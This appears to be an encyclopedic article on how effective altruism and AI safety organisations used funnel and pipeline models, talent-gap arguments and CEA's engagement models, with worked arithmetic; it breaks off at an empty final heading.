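# Funnels and Pipelines in Effective Altruism and AI Safety Field-Building, 2013 to 2026

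## What funnels and pipelines assume

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and take the actions that do the most good with given resources. Some give money to charities they judge unusually effective, and others choose their careers by the same reasoning. 80,000 Hours, which William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded in Oxford in 2011, gives career advice and is named after the rough number of hours in a career. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord founded in 2012, builds and supports the EA community.

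AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Many effective altruists took it up as a cause, and 80,000 Hours now holds that the most pressing problems are mainly ones that AI could cause. People in both circles use "field-building" to mean work that increases the number, skill or coordination of the people working on a problem, rather than direct work on the problem. Someone who runs an introductory course on AI safety is a field-builder, even if she never does safety research.

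Field-builders have used two models, the funnel and the pipeline, to help decide whom to recruit and what to do with the recruits. In a funnel, many people enter at the first stage and fewer continue to each later one. A pipeline is a planned sequence of programmes that ends in a job, with each programme preparing people for the next. Both models are older than EA and had critics before EA organisations borrowed them.

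### The funnel in marketing

Early in the twentieth century, writers on advertising began to break a sale into steps. The AIDA model is named after four of them: the seller wins the customer's attention, holds their interest, creates a desire for the product and brings them to action, meaning the purchase. Textbooks usually credit the model to the American advertising man E. St. Elmo Lewis and date it to 1898. In *The origin of AIDA*, Iwamoto (2024) searched digital archives and found no evidence for this from 1898 or the years around it, and instead credits Frank Dukesmith and Arthur Sheldon, two other writers on selling.

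The funnel came later, as a way to picture the steps. In *Bond salesmanship*, a 1924 manual written for the Investment Bankers' Association of America, Townsend told salesmen to imagine pressing a broad set of facts through a funnel until the customer was considering only one. *The Business Book* dates the first version of AIDA as a sales funnel to 1949, in a book by Arthur Peterson on selling pharmaceuticals.

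Funnel models have also differed in what narrows. In Townsend's, it was facts. A 2009 article in McKinsey Quarterly, the journal of the consultancy McKinsey, described a customer who starts with several brands in mind and eliminates them until one remains. EA organisations adopted the version in which the number of people narrows, as many hear of a product, fewer take an interest, and fewer still buy it.

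A business uses this version of the funnel to find its weak stage. When the Centre for Effective Altruism adapted the funnel to its own projects, it gave the example of a firm with a slick payment process but no website visitors, which should work on the earlier stages. Different stages also need different work. An interesting blog may bring strangers to the site, but customers who are about to pay need answers to their last-minute worries.

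### How a pipeline differs

A funnel can describe a process that nobody planned. A shop has one because more people pass the window than come in and buy. A pipeline has a designer, who decides what people must be able to do at the end and arranges the training to get them there. In practice, people use the terms more loosely. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* calls the funnel "prescriptive" because CEA used it to plan how to draw people further in. But it helps to separate the question of where people drop out from the question of what training would place them in a job.

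American science policymakers had a long and unhappy experience with pipelines before EA existed. In April 1987 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) published *The Science and Engineering Pipeline*, which described students flowing from undergraduate education into professional jobs and projected a cumulative "shortfall" of 692,000 bachelor of science degrees between 1985 and 2010. That figure comes from *Review Process for the National Science Foundation's Science and Engineering Pipeline Study* (Wells, 1992), testimony to a House subcommittee on behalf of the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. Experts told the same subcommittee that the shortage had "never materialized" and that many fields had a surplus of trained workers, according to *Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed* (West, 1992), which gives the projected shortfall as 675,000.

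Much of the confusion came from the word "shortfall". Wells explained that NSF used it for the difference between a historical or expected number and the actual or adjusted one, not for unfilled jobs. The critics whom West quoted objected that the analysts had used a period of peak supply, 1984 to 1986, as their indicator of future demand. The projection therefore depended on how many people had recently entered the pipeline, and it could not show how many jobs were available at the end. Peter House, who did the study, replied that he had meant to describe a hypothetical situation, not make a forecast. He also conceded that he had boasted in a book about how widely government, universities and the press accepted the study's assumptions.

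### A worked example

The numbers in this example are fictitious. Suppose that 10,000 people read a website about AI safety in a given year. One in ten of them takes an introductory course, which makes 1,000. One in ten of those goes on to a research programme, which makes 100. One in five of those finishes ready for a job:

10,000 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 20

The number of people who come out at the end is the number of readers multiplied by the share who pass each stage, so doubling any one of these figures doubles the result, as long as employers will hire everyone who is ready. Doubling the readership from 10,000 to 20,000 produces 40 people, and so does keeping it at 10,000 and having the research programme take one course graduate in five. The multiplication gives no reason to favour the top of the funnel over the middle, but cost may, since an advertisement that brings in a reader usually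 costs far less than a mentor who trains a researcher.

Now suppose employers have only 10 jobs to fill that year. Of the original 20 people, 10 get a job. If the recruiters double the readership, 40 people compete for the same 10 jobs.

| Readers | Take the course | Enter the programme | Ready for a job | Hired, jobs unlimited | Hired, 10 jobs | Turned away, 10 jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
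| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 30 |

The extra readers have added 20 rejections and no hires. Jobs are the bottleneck here, meaning the stage or resource that currently limits total output, so improving anything else adds little. An eleventh job would produce another hire, but ten thousand more readers or a better course would not. In his 1984 book *The Goal*, the management writer Eliyahu Goldratt argued that managers should find the constraint and organise everything else around it. The bottleneck can also move, so a correct claim about where it lies can be wrong a year later. If employers in the example offered 25 jobs, the original readership would leave five of them empty, and more outreach would again lead to more hires.

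Absorption capacity is the number of new people a field can put to useful work in a given period with the managers, mentors, jobs and money it has. In the example, it is 10 a year. A donor who offers to pay 10 more salaries raises it only if someone also has time to supervise 10 more people.

Doubling the readership could still improve the quality of hires, even if the number of hires stays the same. Employers who choose 10 people from 40 may end up with better staff than employers who choose 10 from 20, if they can tell which candidates are best. But employers would also spend more hours on applications, and 20 more people would train for work they don't get.

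Those people can also apply again the next year. *Market share and recent hiring trends in anthropology faculty positions* gives an example in which 500 new PhDs a year want one of 100 professorships and nobody gives up. After five years, as many as 2,000 people are competing for the next 100 posts. In the fictitious AI safety field, with 20 ready people and 10 jobs a year, 60 people are applying by the fifth year and one in six succeeds. With the doubled readership, 160 are applying and one in sixteen succeeds. In practice, some would leave for other work, so the backlog would grow more slowly.

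### The assumptions behind the arithmetic

Anyone who estimates a funnel's output by multiplying its conversion rates assumes that people go through the stages in a fixed order, that those rates stay the same when the number of people changes, that people do not affect one another, and that the last stage has room for everyone who reaches it. The later disputes over recruitment in EA and AI safety are about these assumptions. Researchers in marketing and the sociology of science had already tested some of them.

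Research on advertising and on careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) has cast doubt on the assumption that people move through steps in a fixed order. The marketing scholars Vakratsas and Ambler reviewed more than 250 papers on advertising in 1999 and found little empirical support for any model that takes a customer through set steps. Cannady, Greenwald and Harris analysed data from a long-running American survey that began in 1988 and found that nearly half of the people who became scientists or engineers had not followed the path that the pipeline metaphor implies. A recruiter who tracks only people who enter through the official programme would miss those who take other routes, and might credit the programme with careers that would have happened anyway.

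*The bachelor's to Ph.D. STEM pipeline no longer leaks more women than men* cites a nationally representative study in which 39% of those who earned a STEM bachelor's degree had not intended to enter STEM when asked at school. It acknowledges, however, that the pipeline metaphor may suit academic careers after the PhD, where the steps are much more rigid. Someone with a PhD in literature, for example, can hardly become a professor of physics. How well a pipeline describes a field therefore depends partly on whether employers require a particular credential.

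Conversion rates can change just because recruiters reach different people. Suppose the second 10,000 readers in the example come from a broad advertising campaign, and only 5% take the course. They add 10 ready people, compared with 20 from the first 10,000, so the total is 30 instead of the 40 expected at the original rates.

In *Decoupling of the minority PhD talent pool and assistant professor hiring*, Gibbs, Basson and colleagues (2016) followed biomedical scientists from Black, Hispanic, American Indian and Alaska Native backgrounds in the United States from 1980. The pool of potential candidates from these groups for assistant professorships in medical schools' basic science departments grew 7.6-fold, but the number hired each year had no statistically significant relation to the size of the pool. These groups earned 5,842 biomedical PhDs between 2005 and 2013, yet the departments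 had six fewer assistant professors from them in 2014 than in 2005.

Gibbs and colleagues then built a simulation to test what would change this. At the existing rates of transition, neither exponential growth in PhD graduates nor a large increase in posts raised faculty diversity significantly by 2080. Diversity rose when more postdoctoral researchers from these groups went on the job market and were hired. The bottleneck in the model was between finishing training and applying for the job, so a recruiter who counted only graduates and vacancies would have missed it. The simulation assumes that departments hire without discrimination, so it cannot show how much of the real gap comes from biased hiring.

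Funnels and pipelines assume that people do not affect one another. This is a fair simplification for someone selling carpet sweepers, but a poor one for a community. The Centre for Effective Altruism conceded this when it borrowed the funnel, noting that members talk to each other and so help determine whether others become more involved. They can encourage or discourage one another. A researcher who entered through a course may later mentor three newcomers, so people at the end of the pipeline can increase the number in the middle. A capable applicant who is repeatedly rejected may tell his friends not to bother. Where jobs are scarce, candidates affect one another even if they never meet, because each hire leaves one fewer place for the others.

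Universities offer the clearest evidence on whether the last stage has room. Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024), in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, adapted epidemiology's basic reproductive number, the number of people one patient infects, to count the PhD students one professor graduates in a 20-year career. If the number of professorships stays steady, each professor needs one successor. The average for engineering between 2006 and 2021 was 8.1 PhD graduates per professor, which gives each about a one in eight chance of a tenure-track post. The likelihood fell from 18.5% in 2006 to 10.9% in 2014 and has been roughly flat since.

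The seven in eight engineering PhDs who don't become professors count as a leak only if the purpose of the degree is to produce professors. Many of them go to industry or government, some by preference. The pipeline's success rate depends on which endpoint the person drawing it chooses.

The jobs at the last stage are not interchangeable either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has published a comparison with taxis, in which cabs line up for passengers at the airport while passengers may be lining up for cabs outside a hotel in the same city. Demand for petroleum engineers differs between Texas and Massachusetts, and demand for people with doctorates differs from demand for people with bachelor's degrees. A field can therefore have employers who cannot fill a post even while applicants are struggling to find one.

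## From funding gaps to talent gaps, 2013 to 2018

Early EA organisations had little need to match applicants to jobs, because most of them were asking people for money. GiveWell looked for charities that could do unusual good with more donations. Giving What We Can and The Life You Can Save encouraged people to pledge part of their income to the charities GiveWell recommended. Organisations that recruit donors rarely have to worry about recruiting too many. A charity that distributes malaria nets can use $10,000 from a lawyer as easily as $10,000 from a programmer, and it doesn't have to employ either of them.

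Earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the pay, applied the same thinking to careers. The philosopher Peter Unger had argued in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996) that it would be praiseworthy, and perhaps obligatory, for academics who could earn far more in business to move there and give away most of the difference. The case for earning to give starts with arithmetic. Suppose a graduate could earn $50,000 a year at a charity, or go into finance and donate $100,000 a year. If she goes into finance, her donations pay for two charity workers.

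80,000 Hours promoted earning to give heavily when it launched but later became less enthusiastic about it. In July 2015 MacAskill polled the staff, himself included, on what share of altruistic graduates from good universities should aim to earn to give in the long term, assuming they were open to any career. The four published answers ranged from 10% to 20% (80,000 Hours, 2015). MacAskill said that earning to give was easier to remember than the group's other advice and controversial enough to attract journalists. He regretted how he had presented it because he had not foreseen how firmly the idea would stick. He still thought that far too few people outside EA considered it.

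### Early signs that money was not the limit

By 2013, some people close to EA already doubted that money was its scarcest resource. On a conference call about careers that year, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky described EA as "a little bit money heavy and knowledge poor", a remark Todd later quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. Karnofsky thought the bottleneck had more to do with finding people who knew how to get things done.

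Two years later, Kuhn (2015) listed further signs in *How important is marginal earning to give?* He could not remember an EA organisation that had missed a fundraising target. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, probably had more money than everyone else in the movement could be expected to give. The Gates Foundation employed 1,200 people to help spend its money. At the same ratio of staff to money, Good Ventures would have had about 100 people, but it had about ten. One reader objected that organisations set their targets based on what they expect to raise, so hitting them proves little. The same reader had tried hard to find money for a new organisation, with little success.

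Another reader asked why donating $100,000 wouldn't be better than taking a $50,000 job at a charity. In the discussion under *How important is marginal earning to give?*, a commenter named Carl answered that it would be if $50,000 could reliably hire someone just as good who would otherwise have done little for the world. He gave the example of a programmer who could earn $200,000 elsewhere. A charity can fill such a job for $50,000 only if it has a supply of enthusiasts or lowers its standards. Fewer enthusiasts are available for jobs that are risky or strange, or that first require years of work on a PhD, and a charity may have no good way to use a donation to fill a job like that.

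### What Todd meant by a talent gap

Todd published his post in November 2015 and aimed it at people who already thought they could do much better than give cash to the world's poorest. He granted that anyone who thought cash transfers were the best option should see funding as the main problem, since such programmes could absorb enormous sums.

He defined a cause as constrained by a kind of talent when one more paid worker with that talent would bring much more progress than a donation equal to the worker's salary. He did not say how much more progress was required.

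Two fictitious organisations that pay each employee $50,000 a year illustrate the definition. An AI safety institute has ten researchers, who write 20 useful papers a year, and already has the money to hire an eleventh, who would write two more. Another $50,000 without another researcher would pay for computers and travel, and lead to perhaps 0.2 of a paper. The hire adds ten times as much as the donation, so the institute is talent-constrained. The other organisation buys malaria nets at $5 each. Another $50,000 would buy 10,000 nets, but another office worker would save only enough, after her salary, to buy 2,000, so this charity is funding-constrained.

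Todd also gave a version for economists in terms of elasticity, which is the percentage by which output rises when an input rises by 1%. A cause is talent-constrained when output is much more elastic with respect to the talent than with respect to the money that would pay for it at market rates. At the institute, an eleventh researcher is 10% more talent and brings 10% more papers, an elasticity of 1. Another $50,000 is 10% more than the current payroll and brings 1% more papers, an elasticity of 0.1. In general, if Y is output, L the number of workers, w the salary and M the payroll (w × L), then:

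(elasticity with respect to talent) ÷ (elasticity with respect to money) = (∂Y/∂L) ÷ (w × ∂Y/∂M)

The right side divides the gain from one more worker by the gain from a donation equal to her salary, so both versions make the same comparison.

Todd accepted that employers who are short of people can always turn money into talent at some rate, for instance by offering higher pay, but he thought this was slow and expensive where the skills take years to learn. In a footnote he marked as especially uncertain, he added that a funder who pays computer scientists with no interest in AI risk can hardly tell whether they are making progress or working on the questions that matter to the funder. Close supervision or much higher pay might help, but both cost money. The funder might therefore need people who share its values as well as having the skills, and far fewer people have both.

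### The evidence from each cause

Todd argued that most of the causes EA already supported lacked talent more than money, and AI safety was his clearest case. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge had recently raised large grants, and he thought they might not be able to fill all their positions. He knew of other major funders, including billionaires, who wanted to pay for safety research but thought too few capable people were available to do it. He expected higher salaries to make little difference, because few people were interested in the work and the training took many years. Some funders held back because they doubted anyone could make progress on the problem at all.

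He also pointed to a grant competition run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit to which Elon Musk had given $10 million for AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and advised Good Ventures, had added about $1 million. Todd described this as Open Philanthropy's estimate of what the remaining good proposals needed. Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that the institute had chosen 37 teams from almost 300 proposals to share about $7 million over three years.

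The competition is more ambiguous evidence than Todd's summary suggests. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the institute had planned to award $6 million, which would have forced it to reject a number of promising proposals. So money was the limit until Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, about a fifth more, which was enough to fund every proposal the review panel had ranked among the strongest. The small size of this gap supports Todd's view, as does the fact that Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong proposals than the institute's early estimate had led it to expect. But some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the modest sums on offer were part of the reason. Larger grants might have kept some of that talent in the competition.

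For the other causes, Todd relied mostly on what leaders told him. Most organisations building EA itself reported more trouble hiring than fundraising, and would often have turned down major funding to get one more person who was a good fit. In international development, anyone who founded another charity that met GiveWell's criteria could expect access to tens of millions of dollars. 80,000 Hours had also asked four biomedical professors how much money a year they would give up for one "especially good researcher". The lowest answer was around £100,000, and two were in the millions. These answers concern an exceptional researcher and are weak evidence of the value of an average one.

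Factory farming was his main exception. Jon Bockman of Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities roughly as GiveWell assesses others, told him that vegan advocacy charities had many enthusiastic volunteers but not enough money to hire them. Even in that field, someone who could lead or innovate was worth more than a donation.

Todd thought EA had missed other causes because it began by asking where to send money, which led it to causes that needed money. A philanthropist can't easily improve relations between the United States and China with money, but a young person can join the foreign service and become an expert on them. Climate policy, scientific research and the civil service seemed similar to him, though he stressed that nobody in EA had studied them enough to know how they compared with its existing causes.

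### The forecast

Todd expected the imbalance to grow over the next two to five years. He estimated that donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold in the next couple of years, because many of them had high earning potential and had only just started work. Open Philanthropy was granting several tens of millions of dollars a year and might eventually give away $8 billion. At a 5% return, that sum would earn $400 million a year, and spending the principal over 40 years would add another $200 million a year, so its grants would have to grow many times over. Todd saw no comparable growth coming in direct work. Existing staff would become more experienced, but he doubted this would amount to tenfold growth, and newcomers needed time to learn the skills and earn funders' trust.

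The forecast was much more accurate for Open Philanthropy than for individual donors. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* reports that Open Philanthropy's grants rose from about $30 million a year in 2014–2015 to between $200 million and $300 million by 2017. In the same article, Todd estimated that EA's total spending had grown roughly in line with its membership since 2015.

Surveys of the movement suggest that donations from people who planned to earn to give roughly doubled between 2014 and 2016. *EA donations* (2016) reports that the 316 such respondents gave $2,719,259 in 2014, with a median of only about $783 among those who were not students. In a later survey, summarised by Thomas, 405 such respondents gave about $5.6 million in 2016, or 57.3% of the $9.8 million given by all respondents. The two surveys reached different people, and either could have missed a few very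 large donors, but the increase is far smaller than tenfold.

### The case for staying with funding gaps

Todd granted that focusing on funding gaps had several advantages. Money is fungible, so research that finds a good use for it is useful to every donor, whereas only people with the right skills can fill a talent gap. He accepted that this had made funding gaps the right place for the movement to start. Success is also easier to measure with money, since a charity can add funding to a programme and test the result, ideally in a randomised trial, but every hire is different. And people can donate 30% of their income to doing good, but few employers will hire them for 30% of their working time.

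Peter Hurford had made a more direct argument for earning to give that August. *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people...* suggested that 50% of the movement should do it, and possibly as many as 80%. The Against Malaria Foundation had two full-time staff and could use about $5 million more, or $2.5 million per staff member. People earning to give donated an average of $9,500 in one survey, so it would take 263 of them to supply $2.5 million. Hurford didn't expect most new charity workers to create that much room for donations, and he also worked through a low case based on GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households. He put the share who should earn to give at 29% in that case, but his figures of one person earning to give for every 1.4 direct workers imply about 42%.

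Todd replied that GiveWell had chosen the Against Malaria Foundation because it could use a lot of money with few staff. Someone who used GiveWell itself or the Future of Humanity Institute as the example would conclude that hardly anyone should earn to give. This is a good answer to Hurford's ratio, but the same objection applies to a ratio based on research institutes. A commenter on Hurford's post pointed out that people who go into politics, journalism or academia neither donate large sums nor need EA donors to pay them, so the right share of people earning to give could be well under half even if donors and charity staff should be equal in number.

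Todd wanted fewer people to earn to give, fewer new fundraising projects, and more people to do PhDs or work in think tanks and government. This made recruitment harder, because the movement could no longer treat its recruits as interchangeable the way a movement that wants donors can. When asked what talent they needed, 15 leaders of EA organisations named people who knew the policy world, AI safety researchers, operations staff and managers, and wanted all of them to think like effective altruists.

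### Objections from 2017 and 2018

Critics soon objected that "talent gap" lumped together causes with different needs. Spartz (2018), in *“EA” doesn't have a talent gap. Different causes have different gaps*, estimated each cause's needs separately:

| Cause | People needed | Money needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global poverty | About 10 | About $86 million |
| Animal rights | 100 or more | Depends on the donor's views |
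| Artificial intelligence | About 50 | Little |
| Organisations serving EA as a whole | About 20 | Depends on the donor's views |

She calculated that filling the gap for poverty would take 1,720 people each donating half of a $100,000 salary. She was not very confident in her numbers, especially the one for AI, and a commenter pointed out that 50 more people would be a lot if the whole AI safety field had only about 50.

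Her row on animals reversed the exception Todd had made in 2015. Open Philanthropy had since entered the field and moved its bottleneck from funding to talent. According to *#8 – Lewis Bollard on ending factory farming as soon as possible* (Wiblin, 2017), it had made $30 million in grants over two years, when the world was spending only about $50 million a year on the problem. In a passage of the interview that a commenter quoted to Spartz, Bollard, who ran those grants, said that funding had been the tighter limit until eighteen months or two years earlier, but that talent now was. Spartz added that Bollard had a say over nearly half of all funding in the field, so a donor who disagreed with his priorities could still find plenty of good projects that lacked funding.

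Spartz and Todd disagreed about poverty less than the table suggests. She was counting the people that organisations needed, while Todd's definition concerned how much one more person would add, and a cause can need very few people but gain a great deal from each. Her ten people included about four who might found new charities, and Todd had said that development lacked founders of that kind.

Todd replied in the comments that causes did have different needs and that it was clearer to name the type of talent. AI safety, for instance, badly needed people with deep expertise in machine learning, while global poverty did not. But he defended the general claim. He said it usually meant that people committed to EA could generally do more good through direct work than by earning to give, given 80,000 Hours' view of which causes mattered most. This differs from the 2015 definition, since a field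 can badly need machine learning experts and still have no use for the typical EA graduate. 80,000 Hours stopped using the phrase in its general form later that year.

The founder of Charity Science, which started and raised money for poverty charities, had already complained in 2017 that recruiters were supplying the wrong people. He wrote in *Talent gaps from the perspective of a talent limited organization* that he needed a few excellent people, mostly for senior posts, and that one of them would be worth more to him than any number of solid volunteers or people who donated 10% of their income. He criticised EA community-building groups for counting event attendance and donation pledges, and said they could point to few senior hires from their programmes. He suggested that a recruiter might do better to look only for people who could found organisations in a single cause.

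Several readers suspected that low pay was causing the shortage. The founder answered that he had tried salaries from $10,000 to $50,000 and had not found that higher pay brought in more of the people he wanted. When questioned, he said that his advertisements generally gave no salary and that he often waited until late in the interviews to ask candidates what pay they wanted. He therefore could not learn about people who never applied because they expected the pay to be too low. A researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute wrote that he would probably have turned down his own job if it had paid around $20,000.

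80,000 Hours largely agreed with the founder about quality and replied that it was already moving heavily in that direction. It weighted the career changes it had influenced by their likely impact, and had recently been trying only to produce more of the changes with the highest impact. These were in its "priority paths", the careers where it thought the biggest bottlenecks were. It had also started hiring coaches who specialised in a single cause, and had set up a job board.

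## The Centre for Effective Altruism's models of engagement, 2015 to 2018

Like 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) decided in these years to look for a small number of very valuable people. *CEA's 2018 strategy* (2018) cited Todd's argument that EA was shorter of talent than of money, and gave a low priority to finding new donors. According to *CEA update, February 2018* (2018), the most prominent bottleneck was now a shortage of talented people in direct work, and CEA thought it could find many such people among those already committed to EA. But it could not help every member personally. That spring it published five simple models of the community, which *CEA update, May 2018* (2018) presented as its current thinking. Staff had already used some of them to decide whom to help.

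### Awareness, inclination and fidelity

The awareness/inclination model is the oldest of the five. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, sorted people by how much they know about a movement (awareness) and how favourably they regard it, or would regard it if they knew more (inclination). He imagined a movement of 10,000 people that will eventually grow to a million. A controversial campaign brings in 300 recruits but puts off 1% of the people who might ever join. That 1% is only 100 people at the movement's present size, but 10,000 at its full size. He therefore thought EA should generally prefer persuasion that improves inclination over publicity that only raises awareness.

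In a foreword he added in November 2017, Cotton-Barratt said he had left out the effort of coordinating a large movement. People also differ in how much they can contribute to a given problem, so for some problems the ideal community might be quite small. By 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism had come to think that people's inclination towards EA was harder to change than their awareness of it, so it concentrated on telling people who were already well disposed to EA more about it.

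The fidelity model concerns how much of an idea survives as people pass it on. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan 2017) uses earning to give as its example. MacAskill had published a 15-page paper on the idea in a philosophy journal, but newspapers reduced it to headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan, who worked at CEA, judged a way of communicating by how many ideas it can cover and in what depth, whether the setting makes people willing to change their minds, and whether the speaker can adjust the message after feedback. A long conversation does well by these criteria, and a heated political argument on Twitter does badly on all of them. CEA therefore moved away from the mass media and towards books, podcasts and meetings in person. In *Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong*, a trainer of social media campaigners later accepted the model but argued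 that it was not a reason to keep EA's ideas off social media.

A long conversation reaches only one person at a time, so an organisation that follows Vaughan's advice can talk to fewer people. Its choice of whom to talk to therefore matters more.

### Six levels of engagement

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) used "engagement" to mean three things it expected to go together: familiarity with EA's ideas and a favourable view of them, dedication to acting on them, and involvement in the community. *The Concentric Circles model*, by CEA, places people at six levels, with the most engaged in the innermost circles.

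| Level | Understanding of EA | Commitment | Typical signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audience | None yet | None yet, but might be partial to EA | No contact so far |
| Followers | Some core ideas | Find the ideas plausible but don't act on them | A couple of hours spent on EA: the newsletter, some articles, one or two local events |
| Participants | Core ideas, well understood | Motivated to act | A couple of days spent on EA, or a significant step such as a temporary giving pledge, donations guided by EA research, or a regional EAGx conference |
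| Contributors | Core ideas in detail, and some more advanced ones | Willing to make significant sacrifices | Weeks or months spent on EA: a pledge to give 10% of income, the EA Global conference, an internship, running a local group |
| Core | Most ideas, usually with expertise in some | Have devoted most of their resources | A career dedicated to doing the most good, in an EA organisation or project or by earning to give while staying involved |
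| Leadership | Similar to the core | Similar to the core | Leads a major EA organisation or the community's intellectual development |

CEA warned that the circles measure engagement, not impact. It thought Bill Gates had probably had more impact than nearly everyone in EA, and he had read and endorsed some of the community's research. But he was not part of the core, because he had not engaged much with the community in person. CEA also conceded that the circles are untidy in practice, because people working on AI safety, biosecurity and animal welfare form separate but overlapping communities.

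Some of the signs depend on other people's decisions. CEA chose who could attend EA Global, and employers chose their interns and staff. So a dedicated, well-informed person turned down by every EA organisation might remain a contributor unless she earned to give or started her own project.

### From a description to a plan

In the Centre for Effective Altruism's picture, the circles are the funnel seen from above. The Centre presented the circles as vocabulary that could be used, for example, to say that an article was meant for contributors. The funnel adds the goal of moving people inwards, with projects assigned to each step.

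The Centre for Effective Altruism's *The funnel model* lists five steps. CEA did little for people who had only just heard of EA, though its newsletter and the local groups it supported helped turn some of the audience into followers. Local groups, EAGx conferences, online content and the giving pledge were meant to turn followers into participants. EA Global and CEA's internships were meant to turn participants into contributors. CEA had a grants programme, small events and individual coaching to help contributors become part of the core. It ran some events for leaders but did not try to affect the size or makeup of the leadership directly.

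CEA put most of its effort into the step from contributor to core. It thought many contributors wanted to work full-time on major world problems and were capable of it, so it tried to help them gain the skills and contacts they needed. This choice follows from the talent-gap argument, since a contributor who takes up direct work may fill a gap within months, while a new newsletter subscriber could be years away from doing so.

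CEA also wanted to learn what its most engaged members needed. In August 2018, two of its staff, Vaughan and Hesketh-Rowe, compared these members to a company's "core users". They said that CEA had planned to get its projects for these members working reliably before expanding its support further up the funnel.

*The funnel model* does not include the number of people who reached each stage, so readers could not check whether contributors were the people most worth helping. CEA said in February 2018 that it needed to learn much more about the people already in the community, and it made better data one of its three priorities for the year. The plan also depended on employers having room for the people CEA prepared.

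### Resources, dedication and realization

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *A three-factor model of community building* treats the good a person can be expected to do as a product:

impact = resources × dedication × realization

Resources are the money, skills and other things a person could offer. Dedication is the share of them that she devotes to helping, and realization is how much good each unit of those devoted resources does. In CEA's example, someone earns $50,000 a year and donates 10% of it to a charity that provides a year of healthy life for every $1,000:

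$50,000 × 10% ÷ $1,000 = 5 years of healthy life for each year she works

CEA noted that its use of "dedication" is unusual. A millionaire and a minimum-wage worker who each give 10% have the same dedication in the model, though the gift is a much greater sacrifice for the worker. For people in direct work, CEA treated dedication as roughly the probability that they choose jobs mainly for their impact. Realization depends on which cause a person picks, how carefully they think and how well their job suits them. It can be negative, for example when someone spreads sensational claims about AI and makes the subject less credible.

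Because the factors multiply, an improvement in one does more good when the others are high. Suppose a researcher discovers a charity that provides a year of healthy life for $500 instead of $1,000. The donor in CEA's example, who gives $5,000 a year, can buy 10 years of healthy life instead of 5. A donor who gives $50,000 can buy 100 instead of 50, so telling her about the charity does ten times as much good.

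CEA concluded that it should lean towards people whose impact was already high, but that their impact was probably harder to increase. Someone who gives half her income can at most double her dedication, while someone who gives 5% could in theory raise it twentyfold. In its strategy that year, CEA wrote that people seemed to differ most in their resources, but that dedication and realization might be easier to change.

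### Do some people have 1,000 times the impact of others?

CEA thought that each of the three factors varies more than tenfold even within EA. Since 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, it thought that some people probably have at least 1,000 times the expected impact of others.

The evidence for tenfold variation is strongest for dedication, since some members gave less than 5% of their time or money and others more than 50%. On resources, CEA said that members' wealth and income varied at least a hundredfold, but it was less sure how much their ability to do direct work varied. EA organisations were willing to pay two to seven times as much for a senior hire as for a junior one, and CEA assumed the difference would reach tenfold if it included people these organisations would not hire.

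The figure for realization depends partly on CEA's priorities, because CEA believed that the best work on the long-term future was more than ten times as effective as effective work on global poverty. An effective altruist who disagreed would rank the same people differently.

Even if each factor does vary tenfold, the figure of 1,000 is the ratio between someone who is high on all three and someone who is low on all three. The number of people who are high on all three depends on how correlated the factors are. Suppose that in a community of 1,000 people each factor is either 1 or 10, and 100 people have a 10 for any given factor. If the factors are independent, so that people with great resources are no more likely than others to be dedicated, only one person on average will be high on all three, compared with 100 if the same people score 10 on every factor.

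| Impact of each person | Number of people, factors independent | Number of people, factors rise together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 729 | 900 |
| 10 | 243 | 0 |
| 100 | 27 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 |

Both communities have a thousandfold gap in impact between members, but in the first the gap exists only because of one person, who produces about 15% of the community's total impact. The top 28 people in that community together produce 54%. In the second community, the top 100 produce 99%.

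How the factors are related matters a great deal to a recruiter who can judge only resources. If the factors are independent, the 100 people with the most resources have an average impact of about 36, ten times the average of 3.6 for everyone else. If the factors rise together, those 100 people average 1,000 and the rest average 1. If nobody is high on more than one factor, 300 people have an impact of 10 and the other 700 have an impact of 1, so the largest gap between any two people is tenfold.

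The same holds when the factors vary smoothly. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and if each factor's logarithm has standard deviation s and each pair of logarithms has correlation ρ, then:

standard deviation of log(impact) = s × √(3 + 6ρ)

Suppose each of the three factors follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and someone at the 90th percentile has ten times as much of it as someone at the 10th. If the factors are independent, someone at the 90th percentile of impact has about 54 times as much impact as someone at the 10th. That ratio rises to about 280 if the factors have a correlation of 0.5, and reaches 1,000 only if they are perfectly correlated. With independent factors, thousandfold gaps appear only between roughly the top 1% and the bottom 1%.

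CEA said in a footnote that it was assuming no strong negative correlations, and that positive ones seemed more likely. Intelligent people, for instance, probably have more resources and may be better at achieving their goals. CEA offered no measurements, and there are reasons to expect some negative correlation within EA, because EA recruited both well-paid professionals, who may be reluctant to change careers, and students, who can change their plans more easily but have few resources so far.

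CEA supported its case with people such as Einstein and the most highly cited academics, whose achievements are known only in hindsight. It conceded that success depends significantly on luck and is difficult to predict. Recruiters have to choose people before knowing what they will achieve, and people's expected achievements vary less than their actual ones. Some people in EA could probably still do far more than others, but this is weaker support for a strategy of picking them out early than the figure of 1,000 suggests.

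### What CEA did with the models

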